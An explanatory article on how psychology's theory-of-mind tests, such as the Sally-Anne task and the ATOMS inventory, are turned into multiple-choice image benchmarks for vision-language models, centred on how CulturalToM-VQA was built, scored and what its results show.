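# Theory of Mind Tests for Vision-Language Models: Turning Psychology Tasks into Multiple-Choice Image Questions

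## What theory of mind is, and what an image question looks like

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states (emotions, desires, intentions, knowledge, beliefs) to oneself and others. People rely on it constantly. In an example from the psychologist Henry Wellman's entry in the OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, someone who sees a woman searching through her purse assumes that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and that she thinks it is in there. Since the early 1980s, psychologists have tested this ability in children, often by acting out a short story with dolls. AI researchers now turn those tests into multiple-choice questions about images and give them to vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text.

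A benchmark is a set of such questions with a fixed scoring rule. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar et al., 2025) introduced CulturalToM-VQA, which has 5,095 questions on 394 images of people in particular cultural settings. A shared problem with benchmarks of this kind is that each classifies a question under a single skill, though answering it usually takes several. To say what a person in a picture believes, a model usually has to identify who is where, work out who could have seen what, and follow the wording of the question.

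### The term and the mental states it covers

The term "theory of mind" comes from research on apes. In *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) applied it to any individual who "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because an individual can use a system of inferences about them to predict what others will do. Their list of mental states starts with purpose and also includes knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending.

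Premack and Woodruff's own test was already a picture quiz. Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched half-minute videotapes of a human actor trying to get bananas that were out of reach. The trainer froze the last five seconds on the screen and gave her two photographs, one of which showed the solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the same problem. Premack and Woodruff took this as a sign that she understood what the actor wanted. They had put every object into every videotape, so she could not succeed by matching a stick in the film to a stick in the photograph. But they conceded that this experiment alone could not exclude the possibility that Sarah recognized a familiar sequence of actions and picked the next step. Multiple-choice tests of theory of mind still have this weakness, because a correct choice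 does not show how the chooser arrived at it.

Child psychologists later widened the range of tests. Beaudoin, Leblanc and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Review and Inventory of Theory of Mind Measures for Young Children*, found 220 measures for children under six. These covered emotions, desires, intentions, percepts (what someone sees or otherwise perceives), knowledge, beliefs, and non-literal communication such as sarcasm. The review distinguishes theory of mind from empathy, which it defines as coming to feel another person's emotion while knowing that the emotion is theirs. It also excludes sorting faces and tones of voice into emotion categories, which it assigns to a lower perceptual system. By this standard, an image question that a model can answer by recognizing a smile tests perception, not theory of mind. Al Nazi and colleagues, however, count reading emotions from faces and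 posture as the foundation of theory of mind.

### The Sally-Anne experiment

Most of the classic research concerns beliefs, particularly false beliefs, which don't match reality. When another person's belief is true, a child who reports it correctly may just be reporting the facts. Reporting the facts gives the wrong answer only when the belief is false.

Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built the first standard test on this idea in 1983. *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) retells the story they used. Maxi puts his chocolate in the kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and while he is away his mother moves it to a drawer. The question is where Maxi will look for it when he comes back. According to the 1983 abstract, reproduced on PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* page, Wimmer and Perner gave each child two stories of this type. None of the 3-to-4-year-olds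 pointed to the original place in both stories, compared with 57% of the 4-to-6 group and 86% of the 6-to-9 group.

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, adapted the task to test their prediction that autistic children have a specific difficulty in attributing beliefs, which would explain part of their social impairment. The experimenter showed each child two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checked that the child knew which was which. Sally put a marble in her basket and left. Anne took the marble out and hid it in her own box. When Sally came back, the experimenter asked where she would look for her marble. The correct answer is the basket, although the child knows that the marble is in the box. The experimenter also asked two control questions, where the marble really was and where it had been in the beginning.

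The team tested 27 typically developing children, 14 children with Down syndrome and 20 autistic children. They included the children with Down syndrome to check whether a general learning disability could explain failure. It could not, since 12 of the 14 (86%) answered the belief question correctly, about the same share as the typically developing children (23 of 27, or 85%). Only 4 of the 20 autistic children (20%) answered it correctly, though all the children passed the control questions. Some autistic children pass such tasks in every study, and psychologists still argue about how much of autism the result explains.

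A child guessing between two hiding places is right half the time, and twenty guessing children would give four or fewer correct answers in less than one experiment in a hundred. So the children who failed were not guessing. They named the place where the marble really was. This is an egocentric error, which means answering from one's own view or knowledge when the question asks about someone else's. Three-year-olds typically make the same error. Across 178 studies, Wellman and colleagues found that preschoolers move from below chance to above it as they get older, in every country with data.

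The control questions help researchers interpret the answer to the belief question. A child who missed Anne moving the marble thinks it is still in the basket, and so answers "basket" correctly without thinking about Sally at all. Another child may understand that Sally's belief is outdated but answer incorrectly because they have forgotten where she left the marble. In both cases the answer does not show whether the child understands beliefs, so researchers do not score it as evidence of that understanding.

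Studies differ in how they score a child who fails a control question. *Does evidentiality support source monitoring and false belief understanding?*, a study of Turkish- and English-speaking children, treats the child's belief score as missing. *Relationship between different types of complement syntax and false belief*, a study of Mandarin-speaking children, asked the belief questions only after correct answers to the controls and gave a zero to any child who failed them. The zero is the worse choice for measuring belief understanding, because it counts a memory lapse as a failure to understand false beliefs.

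In practice, few children drop out this way. The children in *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* got between 96% and 100% of the control questions right, depending on the task. When Wimmer and Perner's 4-to-6-year-olds made errors, they had forgotten the first location in only about 20% of cases. Wellman and colleagues describe the general problem as one of competence and performance, meaning that a child can have the concept and still fail because the test demands too much memory, attention or language.

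### Vision-language models and visual question answering

Language models, which work on text alone, now solve written versions of these stories, but how they do it is less clear. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, examined the internal workings of one such model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of components in its middle layers that tracks whether a representation has diverged from the current state of the world, and a separate group in later layers that retrieves the answer. They conclude that the model relies in good part on general-purpose mechanisms, and leave open whether it also computes something specific to beliefs.

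The facts in a written story are already in words, but a model shown an image must first extract them from pixels. The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into three parts. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of lists of numbers, called visual tokens. A fusion mechanism lets a language model use these tokens as it uses words. The language model reads the question and writes the answer.

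Many encoders begin by cutting the image into small square patches. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for an encoder that Google's Gemma 3 models use. It cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches. Averaging over neighboring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each standing for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The encoder mixes information across the whole image before this step, so each token also carries information from outside its square. Still, the eyes of a person in the background may fill only a small part of one square, and many theory-of-mind questions depend on where somebody is looking.

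From there the model works like a language model: it computes a probability for each possible next token given the image, the question and what it has written so far, picks one, and repeats. Visual question answering is the test format that developed around such systems. The model gets an image and a written question about it, and a script compares its answer with a stored one. Questions can be open-ended, but theory-of-mind benchmarks mostly use fixed options so that a script can score thousands of answers without judging free text.

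### The parts of an item

An item is one test question with its image, wording, answer options and correct answer. One of the items in CulturalToM-VQA concerns a group of children, and in slightly shortened wording it looks like this:

| Part | Content | Shown to the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Image | A group of children | Yes |
| Question | Going by their expressions and gestures, which feeling do the children most likely share? | Yes |
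| Option A | Disappointment in the activity | Yes |
| Option B | Nervousness about being outside | Yes |
| Option C | Confusion about their surroundings | Yes |
| Option D | Happiness together | Yes |
| Correct answer | D | No |
| Explanation | A short note on the cues that support the answer | No |

In the simplest version of the test, the model is also told to reply with only the option letter. Options A, B and C are distractors, wrong answers written to look plausible. A good distractor reflects a mistake someone might really make. In a false-belief item, for instance, one distractor would describe the true state of affairs, which is the answer a model would choose if it made the egocentric error. The original Sally-Anne task has only two hiding places, so every wrong choice looks like an egocentric error. *The Path to Fully Representational Theory of Mind* used versions with three and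 four options, where a child can also pick a place that has nothing to do with the story. Wrong answers can then help distinguish egocentric errors from other mistakes, provided that the researcher records which one the child or the model chose.

Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of items. The chance score is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options. A guesser's actual accuracy varies around 25%, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*) over *n* items. For all 5,095 items, the standard deviation is 0.6 percentage points, so about 19 in 20 guessers would score between 23.8% and 26.2%. For a category of 100 items, it is 4.3 points, so scores from about 17% to 33% are compatible with guessing. This range is widest for the smallest category, so that category is the most useful one to check first when reporting results by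 skill.

Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten small open models released between 2023 and 2025, which are well behind today's best. When asked for the letter directly, InstructBLIP-Vicuna scored 25.7%, about the same as guessing, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 57.5%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 93.9%. If Qwen-VL-Chat could answer a share *k* of the items correctly and guessed blindly on the rest, its accuracy would be *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which puts *k* at about 43%. This estimate is crude because a model that can rule out two wrong options has a better than one in four chance of guessing correctly. On a sample of 481 questions, the majority answer of three human raters was correct 98.3% of the time.

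IDEFICS-9B-Instruct (21.0%) and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (15.8%) scored clearly below chance. In a three-year-old, a score below chance points to a consistent wrong idea, but a model may simply have failed to give a usable letter, so this needs to be checked. InternVL-3.5-8B scored 88.2% when it answered directly and 31.9% when the prompt told it to think step by step. The researchers had capped its output at 256 tokens, and it often reached the cap before giving an answer. With a cap of 1,024 tokens, it scored 92.0%. This is another gap between competence and performance, caused by an output limit rather than a child's limited memory.

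### From a watched story to a single picture

A child in the Sally-Anne experiment sees the marble go into the basket, Sally leave, and Anne move the marble. Sarah the chimpanzee saw half a minute of film. A model usually gets one still image, which cannot show that anything has moved, so if the question depends on earlier events, the text has to supply them. Al Nazi and colleagues list this among the limits of their benchmark, noting that static images and short questions leave out how a situation develops, what people say to each other, and what it is like to take part. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) also criticizes most benchmarks in the field for treating the model as an observer of fixed scenarios and never testing whether it can act on what it infers. The child in the Sally-Anne experiment is also an observer, who only watches and points.

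The loss of the linked questions is more serious. The experimenter asks the child about Sally's belief, where the marble is and where it was at first, and uses the last two answers to interpret the first. This allowed Baron-Cohen and his colleagues to say that the sixteen autistic children who failed the belief question knew where the marble was and remembered where it had been. CulturalToM-VQA has about 13 questions per image, but the model answers each four-option question separately and the overall score is a plain average, so no question serves as a control for another. When a model gets a belief question wrong, the score doesn't show whether it misjudged the belief or misread the picture and reasoned correctly from there.

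## Choosing which skills to test

Benchmark developers have to choose which theory-of-mind skills to test before writing any items, and that choice limits what the scores can show. Several recent benchmarks take their skills from ATOMS (Abilities in Theory of Mind Space), the classification of children's tests in Beaudoin and colleagues' review.

### Where ATOMS comes from

The review team searched psychology and medical databases for studies from 1983, the year of Wimmer and Perner's experiment, to October 2019. They kept the 830 studies in English or French that used a scored theory-of-mind measure with children under six. Many studies used variants of the same test, so the team grouped the tests into 220 distinct measures. They then identified the mental state each measure dealt with, which produced seven categories and 39 narrower sub-abilities.

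| Category | What the child has to work out | Example of a task | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | What someone feels, including mixed or hidden feelings | Hear about someone who hides a feeling, and say what they really feel | 23.9% |
| Desires | What someone wants, and how that affects what they do | See an adult enjoy one food and recoil from another, and hand over the one the adult likes | 21.4% |
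| Intentions | What someone is trying to do | See an adult try and fail to do something with an object, and complete the action | 4.3% |
| Percepts | What someone sees or hears from where they are | Look at a card with a different picture on each side, and say which one the person opposite sees | 11.7% |
| Knowledge | What someone knows or has had no chance to find out | Look into a container, and say whether someone who has not looked knows what is inside | 19.6% |
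| Beliefs | What someone takes to be true, even if it is false | Find something unexpected in a familiar box, and say what someone who never opened it thinks it contains | 75.5% |
| Non-literal communication | Why someone says something that is untrue or out of place | Explain why a character tells a lie to spare a friend's feelings | 3.6% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many studies tested several categories. Three of the 39 sub-abilities in ATOMS mix several abilities, such as emotion understanding combined with desires and beliefs, which leaves 36 single abilities.

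ATOMS is an inventory of tests that psychologists happened to build. Two versions of the false-belief task, one about the contents of a box and one about the location of an object, each appear in almost half of the studies. Four sub-abilities appear in only one study each, and 14 of the 39 have only one measure. Beaudoin and colleagues write that they made the classification mainly to organize a lot of data, and they placed each measure under the heading that fit it best even if it involved several. They also complain that existing theories give few details about what theory of mind consists of. ATOMS is therefore a good checklist, but it is weak evidence that the mind has 36 separate abilities.

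### What the review team left out

The team defined theory of mind as forming a representation of someone's mental state, following Geoffrey Bird and Essi Viding's model of empathy. The review therefore leaves out empathy and the recognition of emotions from faces and voices.

Inferring an emotion from a situation is also excluded. The review's example is people dressed in black at a cemetery. An observer can infer from the clothes that this is a funeral, and from the funeral that people are sad, without considering what any particular mourner thinks.

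The team also excluded some skills that come before theory of mind or build on it. Joint attention, in which a child and an adult attend to the same thing, develops early, as do pointing and following someone's gaze. The team treated these as precursors because they show at most an automatic awareness of mental states, and the review was about explicit understanding. Following social norms is a more complex behavior that may rely on theory of mind, but it also depends on things like temperament and values, and other tests can measure it more directly.

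The team did not apply these rules consistently. Of the 37 emotion measures, 19 ask how someone feels in a situation that typically causes a certain emotion, and these are hard to distinguish from the cemetery example. The percept measures also include a gaze-following task. So a matching entry in ATOMS does not prove that a question tests theory of mind. A more useful check is whether the item gives the person a reason to think or feel differently from what the scene suggests, as it would if one of the mourners had hated the deceased.

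### From children's tests to AI benchmarks

Ma, Sansom and colleagues (2023) introduced ATOMS to AI research in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind*. They chose it because it summarized a whole literature, and because tests for young children have simple set-ups that are easier to give to a language model. They sorted 21 existing benchmarks into its categories, but also separated first-order beliefs from higher-order ones, and the intentions behind actions from the intentions behind what people say.

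Most of this work concerned beliefs and intentions. Researchers had studied emotion and non-literal language extensively, but had rarely presented that work as theory of mind. Ma and colleagues also found that most benchmarks mixed several mental states without making clear which ones they tested, so it was hard to say what a higher score meant. Only one of the 21 benchmarks used natural images, and it covered desires and emotions. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) later added about twenty benchmarks to the table, none of which used photographs.

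AI researchers also emphasize different abilities than psychologists do. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label 15,934 papers from four large AI conferences by the abilities they studied. Only 114 directly targeted theory of mind. Of those, 81% covered intentions and 66% covered beliefs, whereas research on children mostly covers beliefs and rarely intentions.

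### Four skill lists compared

Two text benchmarks follow ATOMS closely. For *ToMBench*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wrote 2,860 questions covering 31 abilities. They distinguish a task, which is a type of test, from the ability it is meant to measure. The eight tasks they started with, which psychologists use widely, include stories in which someone commits a faux pas. These tasks covered only 19 of the 31 abilities, so they wrote extra questions for the other 12, which include hidden emotions and differing desires. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is larger, with 46 tasks, 36 abilities and 8,513 questions.

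The list in CulturalToM-VQA has six entries, which Al Nazi and colleagues call both tasks and abilities. For each category, the table shows how many sub-abilities each of the three longer lists has and which of the six tasks is closest to that category.

| Skill area | ATOMS | ToMBench | CogToM | CulturalToM-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 8 | 7 | 9 | Mental state attribution |
| Desires | 4 | 4 | 4 | Mental state attribution |
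| Knowledge | 4 | 4 | 4 | Mental state attribution |
| Intentions | 5 | 4 | 4 | No task of its own |
| Percepts | 4 | 0 | 3 | Perspective coordination |
| Beliefs | 7 | 6 | 6 | False belief reasoning |
| Non-literal communication | 7 | 6 | 6 | Non-literal communication |
| Norm violations | Only faux pas, under non-literal communication | As in ATOMS | As in ATOMS | Social norm violations |
| Several people's minds at once | Mainly second-order beliefs, under beliefs | As in ATOMS | Also third-order beliefs and above | Multi-agent reasoning |
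| Total | 39 | 31 | 36 | 6 |

Chen and colleagues dropped the percepts category because it needs visual cues, which a text benchmark does not have. An image benchmark that copied their list would lose the category that images suit best. Tong and colleagues kept percepts by describing the scenes in words. Their 22 models did worst on this category, with a median accuracy of about 20%, below the chance score of 25%. However, the team produced 300 of the 500 percept questions by swapping nouns in five example scenes, so the result has a narrower basis than the number of questions suggests.

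Al Nazi and colleagues cover percepts, but their perspective coordination task also includes what people know and believe. They merge the most in mental state attribution, which covers emotions, desires and knowledge as far as someone's expression, gaze or posture reveals them. ATOMS divides these into three categories with 16 sub-abilities, and models can be good at one and poor at another. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got 96% on CogToM's hidden-emotion questions but only 62% on its See-Know questions, which are about whether someone can know something they have not perceived. A test with equal numbers of both would give it 79%, which would hide the weakness.

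The six tasks also don't include one for intentions alone, although Al Nazi and colleagues mention intentions when describing several of them. This omission is odd for a picture benchmark, because people who see a photograph of someone reaching for an object naturally wonder what that person is trying to do.

Social norm violations are the main addition. ATOMS includes recognizing faux pas, in which a speaker says something hurtful or awkward without realizing it. To tell that this was a mistake, not an insult, one has to work out what the speaker knew. Al Nazi and colleagues' task also covers inappropriate behavior in general. Suppose a picture shows a guest wearing shoes in a house where everyone else has taken theirs off. A model can use the custom to identify what is wrong without inferring anything about the guest's mind, but it needs more than the custom to determine whether she knows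 she has offended her hosts.

Multi-agent reasoning, the other addition, means tracking what several people believe, know and intend at the same time. Unlike the other five skills, it describes how many minds a question involves and doesn't specify which mental state, so a question about what each of three guests believes is also a belief question.

Fang and colleagues draw the boundaries differently, with a taxonomy of 14 domains that places norms, culture, moral judgment and non-literal language outside theory of mind. Researchers often study these topics together. Of the 114 theory-of-mind papers, 62 also directly studied social reasoning, about 31 times as many as expected if the two topics were unrelated. Questions about norms are worth having in a benchmark about culture, but they should get a separate score so that a model's knowledge of etiquette is not mistaken for an ability to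 infer beliefs.

### The order in which children learn

Al Nazi and colleagues say that they chose their six abilities to reflect key stages of cognitive development. The best-known account of these stages is a scale that Henry Wellman and David Liu published in 2004. It has five steps, which OECS lists from easiest to hardest for children in North America and Europe:

1. Diverse desires: people can want different things.
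2. Diverse beliefs: people can hold different beliefs about the same situation.
3. Knowledge access: someone can be ignorant of a fact.
4. False belief: someone can believe something that is not true.
5. Hidden emotion: someone can feel one thing and show another.

*Picture book reading on the development of preschoolers in rural areas* describes a strict scoring method. The child first says which of two things they want. Their answer about the other person counts only if it is the opposite, so a child who projects their own preference gets no credit. For knowledge access, the child must also pass a memory control question.

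The order of the middle steps varies between countries. Children in China, Japan and Singapore master knowledge access before diverse beliefs. *Culture and the sequence of steps in theory of mind development* found the same order in Iran, although Iranian children mastered the steps as quickly overall as Australian children. The OECS entry attributes the difference to cultural values: Chinese culture prizes the common knowledge that everyone should have, while Americans place more value on individuals having their own beliefs. Consistent with this, parents in China talk to their children more about knowing, and parents in the United States talk more about thinking. Hearing such conversations seems to affect when children master the steps. Deaf children with hearing parents go through them in the usual order, but often reach the preschool milestones only in adolescence.

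The early place of desires in the sequence looks more robust. *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study* reports that children who use English, Chinese, Spanish or sign language talk about wanting before they talk about thinking. Still, *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* calls it uncertain whether each step is necessary for the next, and *Same or different* reports that autistic children show a different pattern of answers.

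### Is what children learn later harder for a model?

CulturalToM-VQA's results are consistent with this, but they mix the depth of the reasoning with the type of question. Al Nazi and colleagues assigned its questions to four levels of complexity, from directly perceiving a mental state to reasoning about what several people think of each other's thoughts. The recent models scored 97–100% at level 1, while even the top performers fell to 56–87% at level 4. But level 1 contains only mental state attribution, and level 4 contains all the other tasks.

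The models' results by task do not follow the order in which children develop these skills. False belief was the hardest of the six tasks for the models, although children usually manage it at four or five. The models did better on non-literal communication and multi-agent reasoning, which the same team places later in development.

Tong and colleagues tested the assumption by arranging six of their tasks in the order children master them. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older model, scored 5% on the first task, about differing food preferences, and 71% on the last, about hidden emotions. That 5% is so far below chance that it may partly reflect unusable answers. GPT-5.1 did much better overall, but its score still dipped to 62% on the See-Know task, in the middle of the sequence.

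The researchers take this as a case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that some things that are easy for people are hard for machines, particularly when perception is involved. Another, simpler explanation is that the two versions of the food task make different demands, though they share a name and a purpose. In the original, a toddler sees a disgusted face and hands over a snack, whereas the model reads a paragraph and chooses among four sentences. Tong and colleagues concede that turning visual tests into text makes them less like the originals.

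Practice with a type of task also affects scores. In ToMBench, GPT-4 outperformed the human participants on false-belief stories but trailed them by about ten points overall. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the many Sally-Anne stories in circulation and to their fixed template. Other models did worst on the same skill in CulturalToM-VQA, where the image shows how things are and the text has to explain what someone does not know.

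The developmental order predicts difficulty better within a single type of question. In CogToM, second-order false beliefs were harder than first-order ones, as they are for children. Adding a layer to the same problem gives a model, like a child, more to keep track of. Across different types of questions, a builder should measure difficulty in a pilot run and use the developmental order only as a reminder to include the early skills. Leaving out "easy" questions about who knows what would have hidden one of GPT-5.1's clearest weaknesses. Fang and colleagues use the developmental order as one source of evidence for arranging abilities, but they give more weight to whether one ability relies on another and do not assume that models develop as children do.

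### A short list or a long one

A long list of skills makes gaps visible and separates abilities that a broad label would average together. Even the seven ATOMS categories can be too broad. In CogToM, models averaged about 95% on questions about one person having several desires and about 60% on the food-preference task, though both belong to the desire category. A wider range of tasks can also keep a benchmark from becoming too easy. In CogToM, average accuracy clustered at 90–100% for questions on tasks from earlier benchmarks, but fell below 60% for many questions on newly introduced tasks.

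Some of that extra difficulty may come from unclear questions. One of the new tasks is about people who misjudge an object because they rely on a single sense. Two trained annotators agreed on the answer to only 71% of its draft questions, and the team found defects in 28% of the drafts, which they revised or discarded. Question writers also have fewer good examples to learn from when a skill is more unusual. A still image cannot show everything on the list, such as what somebody hears, so the text would have to supply most of the information.

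The strongest argument for a short list of skills is that it allows more questions per skill, which makes each score less noisy. ToMBench guarantees only 20 questions for some abilities. For a model that gets 75% right, the standard deviation of a score on 20 questions is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or 9.7 percentage points. That is about as large as the whole gap between GPT-4 and the human participants, so a ranking of models on one such ability would be mostly noise. CulturalToM-VQA averages 849 questions for each of its six tasks, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points. The real uncertainty is larger because many questions share an image and are not independent.

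A reasonable compromise is to report scores for the seven ATOMS categories and label each question with its narrower sub-ability, so that others can regroup the results. At 75% accuracy, each reported skill needs about 470 questions for its score to have a standard deviation of 2 points. Seven categories would need about 3,300 questions, fewer than the 5,095 in CulturalToM-VQA. Reporting all 36 single abilities with the same precision would take almost 17,000.

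## Building the questions: images, wording and answer options

Writing thousands of questions with believable wrong answers takes a lot of work. For CulturalToM-VQA, Al Nazi and colleagues used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that accepts images, for most of the writing. People chose the photographs beforehand and reviewed the questions afterwards.

### From photograph to question

The annotators took the photographs from three existing datasets. FindingEmo has 25,869 web images of people together in natural settings. CulturalVQA and CVQA test cultural knowledge with pictures from 11 and 30 countries, and many of CulturalVQA's questions are only about objects such as food or clothing. A photograph had to meet four criteria:

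1. A viewer can infer someone's emotions, intentions or social role from it.
2. It shows people interacting, or makes their roles toward each other visible.
3. The setting or activity is specific to a culture.
4. Faces or body language express emotion.

The annotators kept 394 photographs: 221 from FindingEmo, 90 from CulturalVQA and 83 from CVQA. The fourth criterion suits questions about emotions better than other questions. For example, a photograph of an expressionless guard with his back to an open door could support a good question about what he knows, but it would fail the criterion.

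GPT-4.1 then processed each photograph in two steps. In the first, it received the picture and a short description from the source dataset, then wrote a paragraph about the scene and three lists of key phrases. One list covered emotions, one covered intentions, beliefs and relationships, and one covered cultural symbols, norms and practices. GPT-4.1 was instructed to infer mental states, so its paragraph was already an interpretation of the picture.

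In the second step, GPT-4.1 received the picture again, along with the paragraph and the lists. It then wrote a four-option question for a given task and difficulty level, with the correct letter and a short explanation. The team had made a table of the task and level pairs they considered sensible. For example, mental state attribution appears only at the two lowest levels, and multi-agent reasoning only at the highest.

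Software checked that every item had one question, four different options, one correct answer and an explanation. Two annotators with a background in cultural studies, who had taken a 40-hour course on the cultures and social norms in the pictures, then reviewed the items for clarity and relevance. Two senior researchers settled the annotators' disagreements. Finally, a program shuffled the options so that models could not guess the correct answer from its position. This seems to have worked, because when the team reshuffled the options for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy changed by about half a percentage point or less on each of the three image sources.

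### Keeping the answer out of the wording

A question like "Why are the children enjoying the game?" gives away an emotion that the tested model should have to find in the picture. Al Nazi and colleagues therefore instructed GPT-4.1 not to give direct hints, describe the image, or say what the people in it feel or do. They also told it to refer to people in neutral terms or by their role.

The instructions also required each distractor to differ from the correct answer by one subtle mistake about a belief, a perspective or a norm. All four options had to be similar in length and tone, and no two could be true at once. GPT-4.1 had to avoid generic negations and irrelevant details, which make a wrong answer easy to spot.

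Some instructions work against these. The question or its explanation had to use details from the cue lists, which name the emotions and beliefs the question is supposed to conceal. At the two highest levels, GPT-4.1 could also move the scenario to a comparable but less familiar cultural setting. The text then has to describe a custom that the picture may not show, which leaves less to learn from the picture.

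The item about the group of children only partly follows the instructions. Its wording mentions expressions and gestures without naming a feeling, as intended, but the wrong answers are disappointment, nervousness and confusion, so happiness is the only pleasant option. A closer wrong answer would be another cheerful state, such as amusement at one child's expense. A second item, about a boy sitting in a basin, has the same flaw: its options are comfortable, worried, bored and upset. Al Nazi and colleagues printed these two items to show that models can guess the answers without the picture, so the items may be worse than average.

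A model may not follow such instructions, but some of them can be checked with a few lines of code. A builder can compare the average length of correct and wrong options, and count how often the correct option is the only pleasant one.

### Checking the counts

The table lists 13 permitted pairs, so one question per pair for each of the 394 photographs would make 5,122 questions. Al Nazi and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 generated 7,092, exactly 18 per photograph, and that 5,095 remained after validation. They do not explain the five extra questions per photograph.

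How strict the review was depends on which explanation is right. If the reviewers judged all 7,092 questions on quality, they rejected 1,997 of them, or 28%. If the 18 kinds of question included five that the team later dropped, the reviewers rejected only 27 out of 5,122, or about 0.5%. The second explanation is more likely because the final 5,095 questions fill 99.5% of the available places. Rejecting 28% for poor quality would have left many more gaps, unless GPT-4.1 wrote replacements.

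One passage in the paper's appendix limits false-belief questions to levels 2 and 3, but the table also allows level 4. The table is probably right, because without that entry there would be 12 pairs and at most 4,728 questions, fewer than the team kept.

Two raters also assessed the quality of a sample of 533 questions. They agreed on whether the answer was valid in 92.1% of cases (disagreeing on about 42 questions) and on whether the distractors were good in 89.8%. The paper does not report what share of the questions passed. Benchmark papers should report the pass and rejection rates too, because readers can't judge the answer key from agreement alone.

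### How models and people scored

Besides the letter-only and step-by-step prompts, Al Nazi and colleagues used a third prompt that instructed the model to list the relevant objects in the picture, their attributes and their relations before answering.

| Model | Release | Letter only | Step by step | Objects and relations first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna | May 2023 | 25.7% | 64.8% | 47.3% |
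| IDEFICS-9B-Instruct | Aug 2023 | 21.0% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | Aug 2023 | 57.5% | 42.1% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Sep 2023 | 43.3% | 50.8% | 45.0% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | Jan 2024 | 71.3% | 60.9% | 76.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Aug 2024 | 92.8% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Sep 2024 | 15.8% | 41.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Jan 2025 | 93.9% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | Mar 2025 | 93.3% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
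| InternVL-3.5-8B | Aug 2025 | 88.2% | 89.1% | 91.6% |

The step-by-step scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-3.5-8B are from runs limited to 512 output tokens. Every model from August 2024 onward except Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 88% or more with the simplest prompt. Llama's score quadrupled with the third prompt, which suggests that part of its problem was the answer format.

The ten models have only about 6 to 11 billion parameters each. The paper calls the best of them frontier models, but much larger commercial models were already available when they came out. GPT-4.1, which wrote the questions, is not among the ten, so the results do not show whether it has an advantage in answering them.

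The human baseline used 481 questions, 37 for each of the 13 pairs. The three raters averaged 98.2% accuracy individually, and their majority answer was right 98.3% of the time. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is only 4.4 points behind the majority, which leaves little room for the overall score to separate newer and larger models. A user would have to look at the false-belief and level-4 questions instead.

The human score shows that people looking at the photograph usually choose the answer marked correct. This is good evidence that the questions are clear, but weaker evidence that the marked answers are true, because the raters knew no more about the people in the photographs than GPT-4.1 did.

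### Choosing the kind of image

Nobody can check what the people in most photographs felt or believed. Other kinds of images provide a firmer basis for the answer key, but they have drawbacks.

| Kind of image | What settles the correct answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Found photographs | The judgment of writers and reviewers | The judgment may be wrong, and models may have seen the picture in training |
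| Staged scenes | The intention of whoever wrote the scene or the dialogue | The acting or the dialogue is unnatural |
| Computer-rendered scenes | The program's record of where everything is | The situations are narrow and the people lifeless |
| Generated illustrations | The story that the picture illustrates | The picture contradicts the story |
| Film clips | The plot, as the question writer understands it | The writer misreads the plot, or the dialogue gives the answer away |

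Found photographs are realistic and varied, which makes them the natural choice for a benchmark about culture, but dividing 394 of them by country leaves few for each. Al Nazi and colleagues compared countries on the 83 photographs from CVQA. InternVL-3.5-8B dropped to 70–75% on those from Argentina and Russia, while models consistently scored above 95% on some other countries. The paper names nine countries in this comparison, so there are at most about nine photographs per country on average. If a model got all 13 questions wrong on one of nine photographs, the country's score would fall by 11 points, so two or three hard photographs could account for differences of 20 to 30 points.

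*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (2026) raises the further objection that the faces, dialogue and surroundings in natural scenes offer shortcuts. A model can guess a feeling from the occasion, as with the mourners at the cemetery. The paper instead uses tabletop scenes in which another viewer sees fewer blocks than the model, and animated triangles that seem to act with intentions. These offer fewer shortcuts, but results on them reveal little about how a model reads real people.

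*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (COCOT)* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes VAGUE, a benchmark that pairs 1,677 ambiguous remarks with pictures, some of them staged scenes and others frames from first-person video. In one item, somebody asks Person 1 whether they are trying to set a record for not speaking, and the picture shows Person 1 drinking while another person talks to them. The remark has four possible interpretations, and only one fits the picture. Because the benchmark's developers supply the remark, they can decide what the speaker means. GPT-5.2 got 59% of the questions right and Gemini 3.0 Flash got 73%, so this design can produce hard questions with ordinary-looking pictures.

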